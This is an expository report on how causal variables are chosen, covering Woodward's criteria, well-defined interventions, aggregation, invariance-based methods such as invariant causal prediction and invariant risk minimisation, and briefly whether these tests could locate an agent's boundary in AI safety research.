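# Choosing causal variables by intervention, and whether the same tests can locate an agent's boundary

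## Why does the choice of variables matter for causation?

A causal model describes a system by a set of variables and how they depend on one another. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the temperature of a room, the dose of a drug, or whether a forest burns. Scientists use causal models to work out what would happen if they changed something, and philosophers use them to explain what it means for one thing to cause another. Both have to choose the variables first, and that choice can change the answer. In 2016 the philosopher of science James Woodward set this out as the problem of variable choice. He argued that the same system can be described in many ways, that some descriptions serve causal analysis better than others, and that it should be possible to explain why.

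### Models, mechanisms and interventions

The usual tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables and equations. Each equation determines one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents whatever the model leaves out. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026) lists structural equations as one of the three main frameworks for causal questions, alongside potential outcomes and directed graphs.

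*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses a forest fire as its running example. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start the fire, F = max(L, M). If the fire needs both, F = min(L, M). The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right side sets the left but not the reverse, so a fire that starts some other way does not make the arsonist drop a match.

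Each equation describes a mechanism, the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. The models assume that one mechanism can be changed while the others stay the same. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), sets X from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes and changing nothing else directly. In the model, X = x replaces the equation for X, and every other equation stays. If either cause is enough to start the fire, then under do(M = 0) the forest burns exactly when lightning strikes.

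Setting a variable is different from observing its value. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

Woodward put conditions on what counts as an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four. Suppose researchers hand out a drug to learn whether taking it speeds recovery.

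- Their act alone must settle who takes the drug.
- The act must not affect recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, as a placebo effect would.
- Whatever prompts the act must not influence recovery by another route either, which rules out giving the drug to patients who are already on the mend.
- The act must leave the other causes of recovery as they were.

An ideal intervention need not be carried out by a person, or even be feasible. Zili Dong, a philosopher who writes on causal inference, points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that it need only be conceivable. Nobody can double the distance to the moon, for example, but we can still use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how that would affect the tides.

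Interventions can also distinguish between models that observation alone cannot. Take Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the solutions, and so the correlations among X, Y and Z, unchanged. But if c is not zero, do(Y = y) changes Z under the original pair and not under the rewritten pair, so at most one pair can be right about the causes.

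### Coarse variables and shared information

Most variables in everyday causal claims are coarse. For example, a detailed description of a roll of two dice has two microvariables, one for each die, with 36 possible states between them. The total is a macrovariable, a variable computed from microvariables. It sorts the 36 states into 11 groups, one for each total from 2 to 12. This division is a partition because each state falls in exactly one group, and the value of the macrovariable identifies that group. Six different states give a total of 7, so the instruction "set the total to 7" doesn't specify which of them to produce. If the effect depends on which state is used, the intervention is ambiguous, a problem that has its own literature.

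Several tests for good variables use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If Y copies the coin X without error, seeing Y removes all of it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once one knows Y. A second, unrelated coin would give 0 bits. The measure is symmetric and takes no account of causal direction. The barometer and the storm share information although neither causes the other, so mutual information becomes a causal measure only when one of the variables is set by do.

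### One train and several verdicts

An engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on schedule. Did throwing the switch cause the arrival?

One variable S can describe the route, with 1 for left and 0 for right. The arrival variable A is then 1 whatever S is. No intervention on S changes A, so under this description the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

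The same route can also be described with two variables, LT for "the train is on the left track" and RT for "the train is on the right track". The equations are LT = S, RT = 1 − S and A = max(LT, RT). The switch was thrown, so S = 1, LT = 1 and RT = 0. If we hold RT at 0 and set S to 0, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so throwing the switch now counts as a cause of the arrival. The railway is the same as before, and the result changed because we replaced one two-valued variable with two.

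Halpern and Hitchcock blame the second description. A train cannot be on both tracks at once, so the combination LT = 1, RT = 1 is not a possible intervention. They would instead use variables for whether each track is blocked, which can be set separately. Even with these variables, throwing the switch still causes the train's arrival under the definition of an actual cause (the cause of a particular event) that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, that definition allows other variables to take values they did not actually have when checking whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. Here, if the right track were blocked, the train would arrive only if the engineer threw the switch.

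But the right track was clear. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are, and count only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. If a blocked track is ranked as abnormal, the answer can be no again.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that repeatedly adding variables to a model can flip the verdict on a single causal claim between yes and no infinitely often, even if every relation among the old variables is preserved. Under suitable assumptions about how situations are ranked by normality, the flipping stops. A new variable can still turn a yes into a no, but the no is then permanent. But the ranking is itself a modelling choice, and Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller could defeat any claim of actual causation by ranking the actual course of events as more normal than every alternative that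 would support the claim.

### Woodward's criteria

Woodward's response to this freedom was to look for reasons to prefer some variables. He quotes the physicist Herbert Callen, for whom the choice of variables is "often the most crucial step in the solution" of a problem. The philosopher Collin Rice, who disagrees with Woodward about how far the reasons reach, sets them out as seven criteria (Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*). In plainer words:

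1. Choose variables for which there is a clear answer to what would happen if someone manipulated them.
2. Choose variables whose manipulation has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. Choose variables that one could, in principle, set independently of the values of the others.
4. Choose variables that satisfy the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects.
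5. Choose variables that allow causal relations as close to deterministic as possible.
6. Look for variables whose causal relations stay stable when background conditions change.
7. Look for variables whose causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) represents the real dependencies accurately.

The third criterion rules out LT and RT. It also rules out a model with one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", since nobody can make her say hello loudly without making her say hello. A model that contains the barometer and the storm but omits air pressure fails the fourth criterion, because the two variables remain correlated and nothing in the model explains the correlation.

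Most of the criteria concern how variables relate to one another, so a variable is rarely good or bad by itself. Dong makes the same point about total cholesterol, which is a poor variable for studying heart disease but might be a good one for some other outcome.

### Goals and interests

Woodward argues that the right variables depend on the goal of an inquiry, but that this does not make causation depend on what people happen to care about. The goals he has in mind are broad ones, such as causal explanation or prediction, and do not include an investigator's fondness for a certain kind of variable. He defends his criteria for choosing variables as effective means to such goals. Once the goal is fixed, he argues, which variables serve it depends on the system under study. A barometer reading is an excellent variable for forecasting storms, but explaining what produces them requires air pressure,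 because of how the atmosphere works. Someone who uses a barometer only to forecast storms makes no causal claim, and so does not disagree with someone who explains them by air pressure.

Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Woodward that the world determines the correct equations once the modeller has chosen the variables, but they call the choice itself subjective: "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." Asked for the cause of a car crash, a traffic engineer may name the road design, while a sociologist names the pub nearby. Woodward can answer that the two are studying different parts of one system, and that each can be right about their own part. That reply seems fair for the crash, but it is weaker when two sets of variables cover the same part and serve the same goal, as happens when one set is a reversible rewriting of the other.

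Rice accepts the seven criteria as far as they go, but objects that they offer no guidance for the many models that have no causal purpose. He also thinks scientists mostly choose from the variables that their measurements, data and mathematical techniques allow, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". The first objection matters little for causal questions, but the second matters more because variables that pass every test may only be the best of those available.

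### Causes relative to a set of variables

Suppose exercise (P) warms the body directly but also causes sweating (R), which cools it by the same amount. Let R = P and let the change in temperature be Q = P − R. In a model with only P and Q, no intervention on exercise changes temperature, because Q is always 0. If we add R to the model and hold it at 0, then Q = P, so exercise does have an effect.

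On one view, causation is relative to a variable set. Exercise is a cause of temperature change relative to {P, Q, R} but not relative to {P, Q}, and there is no further fact about whether it is a cause. Woodward's 2003 definitions read this way, and critics objected that they made causation depend on how people represent the world. In 2008 he answered that X is a cause of Y outright if it is one relative to some suitable variable set, even if nobody has thought of that set. On this answer, exercise was already a cause of temperature change before someone discovered this by noticing the sweating.

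He still had to treat *direct* causation as relative to the variables in the model. In a chain from X to Y to Z, X is a direct cause of Z only when the model leaves out Y.

*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues that Woodward should not have made the change. After it, when only P and Q are considered, exercise is a cause of temperature with no variable in between, yet it is not a direct cause. This distinction makes no difference to what a person could do with P and Q, which is awkward for a theory meant to connect causes with control. Someone could also correctly believe that exercise affects temperature and have no idea how to use that fact. However, Woodward's version preserves the valuable ordinary idea that a new variable can reveal a cause that was already at work. The dispute matters less than it first appears, since both sides agree about what every intervention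 on P, Q and R would do.

Another argument that causation is relative is that interventions come from outside the system whose causes they reveal, so causal questions make sense only after someone has drawn a boundary between the system and its surroundings.

### An agent's boundary as a choice of variables

An agent is, loosely, something that takes in information and acts on it. An agent boundary divides a system's variables into those inside the agent, those at its interface (its inputs and outputs) and those in its environment. If we treat a thermostat as a toy agent, its temperature reading is the input, its target temperature is inside, its signal to the heater is the output, and the room and the heater are the environment. If we treat the thermostat and heater as one agent, the signal is inside and the output is heat. Both divisions describe the same apparatus, and each depends on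 first having variables such as "signal" and "target".

The question has come up in AI safety research, where people want to detect agents inside larger systems. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post by Dalcy on the Alignment Forum, discusses an algorithm that finds agents by intervening on a system's variables and observing which ones adapt. It works on a diagram whose variables already correspond to things like decisions and goals. A real trained system is an enormous graph of low-level computations, which somebody must group into variables before the algorithm can start. If the grouping is arbitrary, the agents the algorithm finds may be arbitrary too.

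So the tests for good variables might be relevant to where an agent ends, if exact versions of them favour some descriptions of a system over others. We would still need to establish whether the tests can locate a boundary by themselves or can only assess one that somebody has already proposed.

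## When is an intervention on a variable well defined?

The most basic test for a causal variable is that setting it to a given value should have one definite effect. Total cholesterol is the standard example of a variable that fails. It consists mainly of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total cholesterol is simply LDL plus HDL, and that a patient's risk of heart disease, in percent, is

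risk = 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL.

A doctor who wants to set total cholesterol to 200 could choose LDL 150 and HDL 50, which gives a risk of 10 + 15 − 10 = 15%. LDL 120 and HDL 80 also add up to 200, but give a risk of 10 + 12 − 16 = 6%. So a total of 200 doesn't determine the risk, even though we know the formula exactly.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call a manipulation ambiguous when the value chosen for a variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical model, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. Across their whole population the chance is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly lower the risk or greatly raise it.

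They consider several honest ways to describe what the manipulation does. A researcher could report both figures, average them using a guess about how people will change the components, or say "can't tell". It would be misleading to report one figure as if it were the only one, as a randomised trial of total cholesterol would. If the trial's drug works by raising HDL, the results look good, but they don't show that another drug could reach the same total and do harm. Randomisation removes confounding (distortion from a common cause of the treatment and the outcome), but the problem here is that different component levels can give the same total cholesterol.

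The same problem can mislead causal inference from observational data. In the model, HDL also causes a second disease, and LDL a third. Each of these diseases is correlated with total cholesterol, but they are not correlated with each other. The usual inference from that pattern is that total cholesterol causes neither disease. But a drug that raised total cholesterol by raising HDL would increase the chance of the HDL disease from 20% to 90%. If we allow for ambiguous manipulations, the right conclusion is again "can't tell". *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) also finds that ill-defined variables cause mistakes in standard causal search, and proposes detecting them by breaking the data into statistically independent components.

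### Definite for one effect and not for another

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the chance of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whatever the mix of LDL and HDL. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on the HDL disease, because that effect depends on how the doctor reaches the total.

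In symbols, a macrovariable X passes the test for a particular effect Y if, for any two microstates m and m′ that give X the same value,

P(Y | do(m)) = P(Y | do(m′)).

Nothing in the causal graph makes the two ways of reaching a medium total equally dangerous. Exact equality would be a numerical coincidence, and methods for learning causal graphs usually assume that such coincidences don't happen. Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow their second example.

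Dong gives a looser account with two conditions. First, the effect of X on Y must be sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions on X. Second, researchers must be able to identify that effect reasonably unambiguously from the intervention they actually have. Dong does not present this as a rigorous definition, and applying "sufficiently" and "reasonably" takes a lot of judgement.

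Total cholesterol fails the first condition for heart disease, and the only solution is to use different variables. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't help, because that amounts to changing HDL. In other cases, researchers can reduce the ambiguity. Two habitats with the same biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, so adding species may stabilise only one of them. But among habitats with similar interactions, biodiversity may have a definite enough effect on stability.

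The second condition can fail even when the first is met. Suppose a person's sex has a definite effect on their choice of college major, both in total and directly, with intermediate factors such as bias held fixed. Dong suspects that researchers still couldn't identify the direct effect, because all their data come from a society in which the bias is always present.

### Treatments, obesity and race

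The statistician Paul Holland proposed the much stricter rule that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. A drug or a diet qualifies because an experimenter can define and assign it separately from the person who gets it, but an attribute such as obesity or race doesn't, because changing it would also change other things about the person. The rule has some appeal, since treatments are usually easy to specify. But as Dong objects, it also rules out mass and chemical composition, which scientists routinely and successfully treat as causes.

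The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 against asking whether obesity shortens life. They required that different versions of an intervention lead to the same outcome, and pointed out that people can lose weight through exercise or diet, with different results for mortality. They preferred to study the effects of diet and exercise directly.

Dong replies that inconsistent results can have two sources. The effect of obesity may itself vary, in which case obesity is a poor variable, or exercise may have benefits unrelated to weight. An intervention that affects the outcome by such a side route is called fat-handed. It violates Woodward's conditions, but this is not evidence against the variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exercise lowers mortality by 5 points and diet lowers it by 3, for the same weight loss. If other studies show that exercise lowers mortality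 by 2 points through routes other than weight, and diet has no side routes, then weight loss accounts for 3 points in both trials and the inconsistency disappears.

That seems logically right, but it only helps if researchers can measure the side effects. Dong accepts that if they can't, Hernán and Taubman may be right that interventions on obesity are ill defined. Whether excess fat harms people in a uniform enough way is a question for physiology. In the meantime, obesity is a practical variable because it is easier to monitor than lifestyles, and a forecaster can use it to predict national mortality without tracking every habit that leads to obesity.

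Dong is more doubtful about race, because people disagree about what it is. One person may think that changing someone's race means changing their genes, and another that it means changing their genes and upbringing. If race is defined partly by ancestry, an intervention on a girl's race also has to change her ancestors. These are different interventions and may have very different effects. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines a society where two racial groups are alike in every other cause of wages, so that only race can explain a wage gap. Dong answers that race in that society is no longer what we wanted to know about, since actual racial groups differ in many ways. Dong concludes that researchers should avoid using race as a cause unless they can first make the concept less ambiguous.

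An intervention may also be poorly defined because the change itself makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We can write an equation from this variable to warm-bloodedness and replace "lizard" with "kitten", but we have no coherent idea of what turning a lizard into a kitten would involve. If we want the test to exclude such variables, being able to write do(X = x) is therefore not enough. People who want this would replace the claim that being a raven makes an animal black with a claim about the genes that control pigment, which someone could in principle alter.

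### Setting variables independently

Woodward's third criterion, independent manipulability, applies to a whole set of variables. It requires every combination of their values to be possible, as McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*. A model can't have LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three separate variables, since nobody can set LDL to 150 and HDL to 80 while setting the total to 200. The requirement excludes variables linked by logic or definition, whose connection would otherwise look like causation.

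What counts as possible is not always clear. If there could have been a second train in the railway example, both tracks could be occupied at once, so the two track variables meet the requirement after all. This changes the verdict on whether throwing the switch caused the arrival. McDonald proposes that a model is accurate only relative to a "modal profile", a specification of what could have been different in the situation. The modeller has to choose this profile before applying the requirement.

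Definitional links can even undermine the notion of an intervention. Suppose a researcher gives a patient a painkiller to test whether headaches cause a rash. Under Woodward's conditions, this is an intervention on headaches only if giving the painkiller is not correlated with any cause of the rash that bypasses the headache. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, constructs a variable that is 1 if the patient eats apples or does not take the painkiller, and 0 otherwise. If the patient is allergic to apples, changing this variable by having the patient eat them can change the rash, so the variable counts as a cause of the rash. It is also correlated by definition with giving the painkiller, which therefore fails Woodward's conditions. One can build such a variable for any act, so nothing would count as an intervention on headaches.

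Eating an apple and skipping the painkiller both set the artificial variable to 1, but only eating the apple affects the rash. Rejecting the variable as ambiguous for this reason relies on the results of interventions, which the variable has put in doubt. Hoffmann-Kolss would instead exclude variables whose values group together things with very different causal powers. Her rule allows "eats apples or apple products" because the same substances cause the effects in both cases. This seems reasonable, but it requires some idea of what things can do before we start testing variables by intervention.

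### Confounding that comes from adding things up

An ambiguous variable can also make a relation look confounded when it isn't. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) count X and Y as confounded if P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y | do(X = x)), meaning that observing a value of X and setting X to that value give different distributions of Y. In their simplest example, two identical shops each sell two products whose sales vary independently, and the owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold.

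Let the prices be $2 and $10, and let the sales of both products vary by the same amount. (These numbers are invented.) In the past records of either shop, each extra item goes with $6 more revenue on average. The two owners then run different experiments:

- Owner A sets the total by reproducing the mix of products that normally goes with it. Revenue rises by $6 per item, as in the records, so the relation looks unconfounded.
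- Owner B sees how much of the cheap product has sold, then uses advertising to adjust sales of the expensive one until the total is right. Revenue rises by $10 per item, so the relation looks confounded.

Owner B's equation is revenue = 10 × total − 8 × cheap items. The number of cheap items acts like a confounder because it is correlated with the total it is part of, but there is no common cause, and revenue is just price times quantity. In general, with prices a₁ and a₂ and sales variances v₁ and v₂, the slope in the records is (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂)/(v₁ + v₂), while Owner B's method gives a₂, and the two are equal only if the prices are the same.

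Adding things up can also hide real confounding. Suppose a shop runs a promotion, and everyone who buys a discounted item also buys one at full price. The promotion then affects both full-price sales and revenue, so it is a common cause. If the owner sets full-price sales directly, the extra revenue from the promotion no longer rises and falls with them. But if full prices differ enough, the owner can make up the difference by changing the mix of full-price products so that the experiment matches the records. The relation between the totals then meets the definition of "unconfounded", although the promotion still affects both. If all full prices are equal, changing the mix doesn't affect revenue, so the owner can't make up the difference.

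Zhu and colleagues conclude that an intervention on a total is usually well defined only with a rule for choosing the microstates. Owner A's rule, which they call natural, is to use whatever mix of microstates normally goes with that total. They prove that if the detailed relation is unconfounded, the relation between the totals is also unconfounded under this rule. Owner A can apply the rule without knowing the detailed equations.

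The natural rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the population and may not carry over to another one. In Spirtes and Scheines's first model, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL. Under the natural rule, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 61% chance of heart disease. If we swap those two percentages and leave the biology unchanged, the chance is 29%. Some cases in physics avoid this problem. For a gas in equilibrium, the spread of molecular arrangements at a given volume or pressure is the same whether someone has set that value or merely observed it.

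Social science probably has fewer such cases. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines studies that use instrumental variables, which are outside influences that shift a treatment and affect the outcome only through it. It argues that in many of these studies, it is highly plausible that the effect of an aggregate treatment depends on which components make it up.

### Rival variables that pass

If a description is fine enough, interventions on its variables are automatically well defined, because each value can be realised in only one way. However, Dong notes that coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, so some ambiguity may be worth accepting. Grouping microstates that have the same effect also gives coarse variables on which interventions are well defined, and there are ways to check whether a whole coarse model agrees with the fine one beneath it.

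Variables at the same level of detail can also pass and still disagree. Return to the invented formula for heart disease, and describe the patient by LDL and total cholesterol instead of LDL and HDL. Since HDL is the total minus LDL, the formula becomes

risk = 10 + 0.3 × LDL − 0.2 × total.

Each pair of values now corresponds to exactly one state, so every joint setting has a definite effect. If we use only totals larger than the LDL values, we can set the two variables in any combination. But raising LDL by 10 now adds 3 points to the risk instead of 1, because HDL has to fall by 10 to keep the total fixed. Total cholesterol also appears to protect the heart.

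The two descriptions give the same risk for every combination of LDL and HDL. They differ over what to hold fixed when LDL changes, and requiring a definite effect doesn't settle that. We might still prefer LDL and HDL if their separate effects changed less when something else in the body changed, but that stability is a separate requirement.

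## What makes a causal relation stable, and can stability select variables?

Go back to the heart patient whom we can describe either by LDL and HDL or by LDL and total cholesterol. Both descriptions give the right risk, but they behave differently when something in the body changes. Suppose a drug halves the protection that HDL provides, from 0.2 points per unit to 0.1. With LDL and HDL, the formula becomes

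risk = 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL,

and the effect of LDL is the same as before. With LDL and total cholesterol, it becomes

risk = 10 + 0.2 × LDL − 0.1 × total.

Both effects have now changed, although the drug only altered what HDL does. A researcher who measured the effect of LDL before the drug existed could still use that figure if the variables were LDL and HDL, but not if they were LDL and the total. That is a reason to prefer LDL and HDL. The stability test applies the same idea generally, by selecting variables whose relations keep holding when other things change.

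### Invariance and stability

A relation is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on the cause or when other parts of the system change. Invariance under interventions on the cause separates causes from mere correlates. The link between barometer readings and storms, for example, breaks when someone changes the reading by hand. But a causal relation need not survive every intervention. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is heavy enough to permanently deform it.

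The stability of a causal relation is its degree of invariance, meaning how wide a range of changes and background conditions it holds under. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) separates the question of how stable a relation is from whether it is causal at all. He calls a causal relation sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in slightly different ones, and insensitive if it would still hold in those.

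One of his sensitive cases comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have had that job takes another one, and so on. As a result, people marry different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Much later, one of their descendants, N, dies. N's death depends on the letter, because N would never have existed without it. But if N's great-grandfather had left a certain bar a little earlier, he would not have met N's great-grandmother, and the letter would not have led to N's death.

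Shooting someone through the heart at close range is an insensitive cause of death because few changes in the circumstances would save the victim. The victim might survive if the shooting happened in a hospital where the world's best heart surgeon was waiting with an artificial heart.

Each case involves two claims, one about what happens if the cause occurs and one about what happens if it doesn't. "If Lewis doesn't write the letter, N doesn't die" is robust, because in most such scenarios N never exists, but "if Lewis writes the letter, N dies" fails easily. Woodward argues that people's judgements depend mainly on the claim about the cause occurring, which would explain why the letter seems an odd cause of death.

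The choice of variables affects stability. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle. The exact momentum of the rock may determine the exact pattern of broken glass, but a slight change in the wind would change the pattern. "The rock hits the bottle" and "the bottle breaks" are coarser variables, and the relation between them holds under many such changes.

Adding variables can also make a causal relation more stable. Suppose a genotype produces a trait only if the organism develops between 15°C and 18°C. If temperatures often fall outside that range, the relation between genotype and trait is unstable, but a relation that includes temperature as another cause is stable. Adding intermediate steps can have a similar effect. Suppose Billy has promised to smash a bottle with a rock if Suzy scratches her nose, and to leave it alone otherwise. The relation between the scratching and the broken glass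 is fragile, but each step in between (Billy's promise leads him to throw, and his throw breaks the bottle) is more stable.

How stable a relation is also depends on which changes we count. Economists don't worry if a generalisation would fail after surgery altered people's brains, but they would worry if it failed whenever relative costs changed. For genetic causes, changes in social practices matter a lot. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a hypothetical society that denies education to people with dark skin. Genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy there, but only while the discrimination lasts, so it would be misleading to call the illiteracy genetic.

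Woodward accepts that human interests may influence these judgements, but replies that we can state which changes we have in mind. People may disagree about whether a steel barrier between Suzy and the bottle is a far-fetched possibility, but they can agree that her throw wouldn't break the bottle if the barrier were there. This makes stability objective relative to a stated set of changes. It leaves open which set to use, and the same problem arises in the statistical methods.

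### Independent mechanisms

Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which extends invariance to a whole system, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Economists have long called this property autonomy, and the definition of an intervention relies on it.

The principle can help show which way causation runs. Suppose X1 has variance 1 and Y = X1 + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. We can describe the pair causally, by how X1 varies and how Y depends on it, or in reverse, by how Y varies and how to estimate X1 from it. If the variance of X1 rises to 4, only the distribution of X1 changes in the causal description. In the reverse description, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 and the slope for estimating X1 from Y rises from 0.5 to 0.8. One change to the system appears as two, which suggests that the reverse description has cause and effect the wrong way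 round.

The principle is an assumption about the world, and it fails when one part of a system adapts to changes in another, as an agent may do. A test for agents, discussed later in the report, relies on this failure.

### Choosing among given variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a chosen variable Y. Researchers need data from several environments, such as different laboratories, years or experimental conditions. They don't need to know what differs between the environments. They do have to assume that nothing alters the mechanism of Y itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The distribution of Y given its direct causes is then the same in every environment. The method has four steps:

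1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in all environments. In a linear model, this means checking that the regression slopes and the spread of the errors don't change.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Keep only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

Suppose the example also includes an effect of Y, X2 = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. X1 has variance 1 in both. A third environment, C, has the same noise variance in X2 as A, but X1 has variance 4. All the variables are normally distributed. The slope for predicting Y from X2 is their covariance divided by the variance of X2. This slope is 2/3 (about 0.67) in A and 2/6 (about 0.33) in B.

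| Predictors of Y | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 2 | error variance 5 |
| X1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 |
| X2 | slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 | slope 0.33, error variance 1.33 | slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 |
| X1 and X2 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.8 and 0.2, error variance 0.8 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 |

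With data from A and B only, the method doesn't identify any cause. {X1} passes, while {X2} and {X1, X2} fail. The empty set also passes, because Y has variance 2 in both environments. The method selects only variables that belong to every passing set, and the empty set contains none. This is reasonable, since X1 behaves the same way in A and B and we haven't seen what happens to Y when X1 changes.

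Environment C provides that information. With all three environments, only {X1} passes. A and C alone would be enough, because {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass there and X1 is the only variable they share.

If each test wrongly rejects an unchanging relation at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable the method selects is a direct cause of Y. This is because the true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and the method selects only variables that belong to every subset that passes. When the true set passes, every selected variable must therefore be in it. Researchers can test any number of subsets without weakening the guarantee, because it depends only on the test of the true set.

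But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the method finds all the causes, or any of them. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normally distributed noise, it finds them all if someone intervenes separately on every variable except Y and sets each one to a value other than its usual average. The method can fail if the variables are set to their averages. Suppose Y = U + V + noise and V = −U + noise, where the noise terms of U and V have equal variance. Setting either U or V to 0, its usual average, leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes the test and the method finds neither cause.

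In gene-knockout data, Peters and colleagues found one gene whose activity varied more after knockouts of other genes than in ordinary conditions, so the empty set of predictors failed the stability test. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a candidate cause of the first.

The method can also expose a poorly chosen variable. Suppose researchers test total cholesterol as the only candidate cause of heart disease. If the mix of LDL and HDL differs between their environments, total cholesterol's relation to heart disease will usually differ too, and the variable will fail. But it will pass if the mix is the same everywhere, and the ambiguity will go unnoticed.

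### Learning new variables

Many systems don't come with sensible candidate variables. In a photograph, for example, the individual pixels aren't the causes of interest. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore tried to learn stable variables from raw data. Their motivating example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows in its training photos are on grass and most of the camels are in deserts, it can learn that green means cow, and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one collection of photos are on grass and 90% in another, the variation suggests that the link between cows and grass is unreliable.

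Invariant risk minimisation looks for a function Φ that turns the raw data X into features, such that the same rule for predicting Y from those features is the best possible one in every training environment. For common measures of error, this means that the average value of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment. Among the functions that meet this condition, the method chooses the one with the lowest total error, because a function that always returns the same number can also meet the condition.

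The condition is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version. It treats Φ(X) itself as the prediction and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the error in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error. If rescaling doesn't help in any environment, the penalty is zero.

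They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with one label for 0–4 and another for 5–9. They made 25% of the labels wrong and coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training, which minimises the total error, produced a model that relied on colour and did worse than chance in the test. The new method did worse in training but better in the test.

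Such a method learns new variables, which is a more ambitious use of stability than choosing variables from a list. Arjovsky and colleagues also see invariance as the main feature of causation. They point out that the ideal gas law holds across experimental conditions even though it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which. But this means an invariant relation can leave the direction of causation open.

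### How learned invariance can fail

A learned variable may be stable only in the environments that researchers sampled. Suppose grass and blue sky are both signs of a cow, with strengths 2 and 1 in one collection of photos and 1 and 2 in another. (The numbers are invented, and both features are equally noisy.) Neither sign is stable, but their sum has strength 3 in both collections, so a method that can build new variables could build "grass plus sky", which would pass the stability test. In a third collection with strengths 1 and 1, the sum would have strength 2 and fail the test.

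Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this for a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies with the environment. If the raw data are a linear mixture of these features, invariant risk minimisation finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. Complex data such as images probably have far more varying features than there are training environments, so this condition is hard to meet. The result assumes unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more photos from the same environments wouldn't help.

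When the mixture isn't linear, the results are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can satisfy the practical objective almost perfectly and nearly match the right predictor on the training data, but behave like an ordinarily trained one in sufficiently different environments. If the varying features point the opposite way in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. They derive similar results for several proposed alternatives to the method.

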